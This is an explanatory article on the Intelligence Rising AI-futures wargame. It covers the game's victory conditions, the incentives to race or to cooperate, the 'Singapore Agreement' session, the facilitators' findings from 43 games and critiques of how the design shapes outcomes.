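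Some wargames have a "white cell", one or more people who take part only to rule on the players' moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that this can help when a game needs objectivity or when players might distrust the facilitator. A white cell for Intelligence Rising could include a specialist on China and someone who doubts that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. The rulings would then depend less on one view, but the game would be more expensive to run. A cheaper check would be to give several facilitators the same written moves and have each set the odds alone. If their odds differed widely, the choice of facilitator would matter a great deal. Facilitators who gave similar odds could still share a mistake, so the test would need people from outside the designers' network.

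## How the rules produce racing, cooperation and safety tradeoffs

Since the 2020 redesign, the game has had formal conditions for winning and losing. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* lists two ways for a team to win and two ways for everyone to lose:

- A team wins if one of its powers is 3 points higher than the next highest and stays that way for a full turn. The budget counts as a power here.
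- A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS.
- Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0.
- Everyone loses if a team develops AGI or CAIS with insufficient safety measures.

The "next highest" score presumably belongs to another team, since a team with uneven scores could otherwise win without beating anyone. The slides don't cover what happens if time runs out before any of these outcomes, or whether two teams with safe systems would share the win.

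### Why speed and secrecy pay

Under the first condition, a team's power matters only relative to its rivals'. If China has 7 points of cyber power and the United States has 4, China will win unless another team closes the gap within a turn. The others can build up their own cyber power or attack China's. The waiting period warns them of the threat, but it also gives them a reason to attack quickly.

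In the race to radically transformative AI (RTAI), a company that finishes one turn late may find that the game is already over. The leading company has reason to work in secret, because rivals can build on any research it publishes and will know whom to attack if its lead is visible. Its rivals then have to guess how close it is to finishing, and if they fear it is close, they will hurry too.

The leader must also choose between deploying now and spending another turn on safety. Suppose Alphabet's system has a 60% chance of being safe today and would have a 90% chance after another turn of safety research. If Alphabet waits, Tencent might deploy first, with a system that also has a 60% chance of being safe. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the first deployment ends the game. The better choice depends on how likely Tencent is to deploy first and how much Alphabet's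 players value a safe victory for Tencent. This table counts Alphabet's own victory as worth 1 and a shared defeat as worth 0.

| Value to Alphabet of a safe Tencent victory | Alphabet should wait if Tencent's chance of finishing first is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |

If Alphabet's players think losing to Tencent is no better than a catastrophe, a risk of just over one in three that Tencent will finish first is enough to make them deploy a system with a 40% chance of disaster. If they only care that somebody succeeds safely, they should wait even when Tencent will probably finish first. The published conditions don't rank a rival's victory above a shared defeat, so players have to decide for themselves how much better it is.

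### Who pays for safety, and why teams still make agreements

One unsafe system ruins the game for everyone, so every team benefits when the leading company does more safety research. But a company that puts talent into safety has less left for the race, so each team would prefer that someone else did the work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies approaching RTAI often try to persuade governments to invest in safety, or to coordinate the investment, so that the companies don't have to provide all the resources themselves.

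A company may keep its safety research private because publishing it would reveal how its most capable systems work. Even if it shares the research, a rival may lack the time or skill to adapt it to a different system. The facilitators have come to expect teams to contribute unequally, but they still think it is important for some teams to pay for shared safety research, even if others take advantage of them.

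An agreement can improve a team's position in several ways. If everyone slows down, the leader has less reason to fear losing the game by waiting. Teams can divide the safety work, and peace between them protects global stability. They can also promise that the losers will keep their independence, which makes a rival's victory easier to accept. These benefits depend on the teams believing each other, but they choose their moves before they can see whether anyone has cheated.

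### The "Singapore Agreement"

The facilitator and several players later published their recollections of an early online game in which the teams were the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. The China player had played before and spent heavily on secret moves from the start.

The American team wanted cooperation and first proposed a pledge to publish all safety results while leaving capabilities research private. Within about three turns, the teams had signed the more ambitious Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where they negotiated most of it. The United States would stop Alphabet from advancing AI capabilities, China would do the same with Tencent, and safety research would be public. On paper, a team could now work on safety without another signatory using the time to get ahead. But the agreement had no arbiter and gave the governments no sure way to inspect anyone's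 work.

One clause in an early draft would have committed China to a ban on hacking and reduced its cyber power by a point. The Chinese player left it out when copying the text into a new draft, and the American player signed in a hurry without noticing. The time limit on each turn made this kind of mistake more likely. The omission mattered a lot later because China remained free to build up the one power in which it was pulling ahead.

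The American players expected the agreement to freeze AI progress. Then the facilitator explained that companies nobody played, such as Sony and OpenAI, would continue their research. Alphabet and Tencent used soft power to persuade those companies to stop, but some continued. Because the facilitator can introduce progress from outside the teams, the signatories had given up their own research without ending the race, and Alphabet's player began to worry that someone else would finish first.

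Meanwhile, China approached the first victory condition through its lead in cyber power. The American players saw that one research project could stop China from winning but would break the agreement. They told Alphabet they would ignore its development of autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and researched human-level decision-making, which opened the way to AGI. Its player reasoned that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety research, so if anyone was going to build AGI, it should be Alphabet. The American team had also put all its talent into safety research that would help.

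Alphabet's player had wanted to do this in secret but didn't understand how secret moves worked. By the time the talent was assigned, it was too late to hide the project. The player had also thought that the research alone would produce AGI, but another step remained. So Alphabet revealed its breach before it could win. The American team had already used both of its policy actions, so it could not intervene.

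China then spent 3 points of hard power and 7 of cyber power on an attack against Alphabet. The Chinese player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator said that other countries would condone military force. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. Under the dice rule in the player slides, one die would have had a one-in-three chance of success.

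The American team tried to join a coalition under Chinese leadership, but Congress would not approve it, and the United States answered the attack with nuclear weapons. China's cyber network was widespread enough to survive, and it gave China a decisive advantage. China then spent years validating a CAIS system before deploying it. A roll of a ten-sided die determined that the system was safe, and China used it to establish communist rule over the world.

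One of the American players later regretted giving Alphabet permission to defect. The player realised too late that another team's victory would have been better than a shared defeat, and had felt some pressure to ignore this for the sake of a fun, competitive game. The player also complained that the rules allowed one team to win or everyone to lose, but didn't allow everyone to win together. Early in the game, the American team had cooperated because this player liked the idea of cooperation, even though the rules didn't reward it.

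Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as "implicitly zero sum, not explicitly". In a zero-sum game, one side can gain only what another side loses. The contest for a 3-point lead is zero-sum, but the shared defeats are not, since every team gains by avoiding them. Several teams can also deploy safe systems in the same turn. Still, as the player said, the published conditions include no victory for keeping the peace or for agreeing not to build RTAI.

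### What the facilitators found in 43 games

The broader evidence comes from the facilitators' 43 games, which took almost 200 hours. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which is unusually concerned about AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38, of which seven were for think tanks or NGOs, seven for university courses and four for AI companies. The facilitators found most of these groups by word of mouth, mainly among people already interested in AI strategy and risk.

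The three facilitators worked largely from memory, helped by their forms for 17 of the games and the reports they had written for clients after about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any games, gave each facilitator a summary of the records from their own games. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to three questions, about lessons for policymakers, recurring behaviour and changes in their own views. They grouped the answers in a session that Saeri led. Working separately made it harder for one facilitator to set the agenda, but the method doesn't produce counts, so many of the findings use phrases such as "quite a few games".

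When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In most games, governments also backed their companies with funding, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority of games, the two states competed directly, which often required them to take control of a company first.

In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from achieving RTAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a runner-up will often feel justified in doing this because it may see a rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety efforts by the leader fail because a state that was behind started a conflict to avoid living permanently under its rival's values. In terms of the Alphabet example, the runner-up valued a rival's safe victory so little that greater safety did not reassure it.

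This led the facilitators to favour treaties that protect each state's autonomy after someone develops RTAI. They have even become more willing to accept China winning the race, as long as Western states keep their independence. But a winner could break its promise once nobody was strong enough to enforce it. To prevent this, rivals might have to build safeguards into the AI systems and inspect each other's most sensitive projects, which states have never done on that scale.

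Teams agreed to slow down or develop RTAI jointly in only a few games, and they often defected. Negotiations in the last turn usually failed. Teams had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and then signed treaties with strong verification. Players rarely prioritised audits of AI companies, even though they knew that others might cheat.

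### Pausing early and delaying late

In these games, no team accepted the facilitator's offer to delay RTAI over imminent safety concerns. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that pausing AI development before AGI or CAIS often led to better outcomes.

Teams give up less by pausing early, when nobody has a winning system and there are still turns left to do safety research and check that the others are complying. RTAI often arrives in the final turn, sometimes for several teams at once. A team that delays then may be one roll away from victory and may never get another turn to claim it. Real companies would also face rivals, but they wouldn't have to finish within a four-hour session.

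China's years of validation in the Singapore Agreement game look like an exception, if that game was one of the 43. But China had already crippled its rivals, so it could wait with little risk that someone else would finish first.

It is less clear how much the early pauses themselves improved the outcomes. Players who can agree on a pause are probably better at cooperating in general. The facilitators also decided what the pauses achieved, and they already believed that more time for safety would help. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also call such cautious approaches "perhaps less realistic".

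### How far the rules decide the result

In the 2025 Paris session, the game put human-level AI within reach by 2027. TIME objects that if the designers' assumptions about the speed and danger of AI are wrong, the game's scenarios will have little relation to reality.

The designers agree that the game is a flawed way to predict the future. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". He told Axios that he would like members of the Trump administration to play, to help them see the need for coordination. Modeling Cooperation, the group that maintains the game's web application, describes the workshops as being about "the risks of unfettered AI competition" in its funding proposal, *Modeling AI competition dynamics for better governance*. Organisers can reasonably design a training exercise to teach that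 lesson, but the exercise is then not neutral evidence that the lesson is true.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games has made them much more worried about a real-world military conflict over AI. The game is designed to convey urgency, and it may well have that effect on the people who run it as well as on the players.

The rules make some racing very likely, because players must assign all their talent every turn and can win by finishing first. The unpublished odds in the safety check determine how often a race ends in catastrophe.

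Players had more choice about how to respond. In Paris they could have put some talent into safety. The American team in the Singapore Agreement game could have looked for another way to keep China from winning, and Alphabet could have stopped at cyber weapons. In nearly all of the 43 games, a team could have accepted the facilitator's offer of a delay. Some players did coordinate and pause, so the rules don't make recklessness inevitable.

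The victory conditions also do not reward speed alone, because RTAI must be safe to count as a win. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, started a classified government exercise in 2022 that played out the American and Chinese sides of the real AI race. He similarly told TIME that he sees no contradiction between safety and trying to win, since a country wins only if it ends up with AI that works for it. Players need safety research to win the game, so when they neglect it, fear of a rival is a better explanation than the wording of the rules.

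Changing the victory conditions would help to test that explanation. In the unofficial *AGI development role playing game*, the organisers can declare winners according to goals that each group set at the start, so several groups can win. Intelligence Rising could let all teams win together if they reach the last turn with high stability and no unsafe RTAI. If similar players still raced, the lack of a cooperative victory would be a less convincing explanation for the races in the current game.

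### Effects on players

CSER says the team surveys participants before and after the exercise, observes them during play and collects assessments from facilitators. It promises academic papers on the results "shortly". Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention a separate study that uses surveys and interviews to examine how the game influences players. The team does not appear to have published any of these results as of December 2026.

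The evidence so far is mostly what facilitators noticed during games and just afterwards. They report that players' beliefs can change a great deal and that the game makes people more willing to discuss transformative AI at work. Players also seemed to become humbler about strategic plans after other teams wrecked theirs. Many still resisted the idea that a single company could grow rich enough to control the future. These observations don't show how long any change lasts, or whether a talk on the same subject would have worked as well.

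Players can also learn different things from the same session. The American player in the Singapore Agreement game came away with a much stronger sense of how a few minutes of confusion could lead to disaster. The Chinese player concluded that political actors who hide their intentions and build up power covertly can outmaneuver those who are open about their good intentions. A survey that asked only whether players had become more worried about AI could miss that difference.
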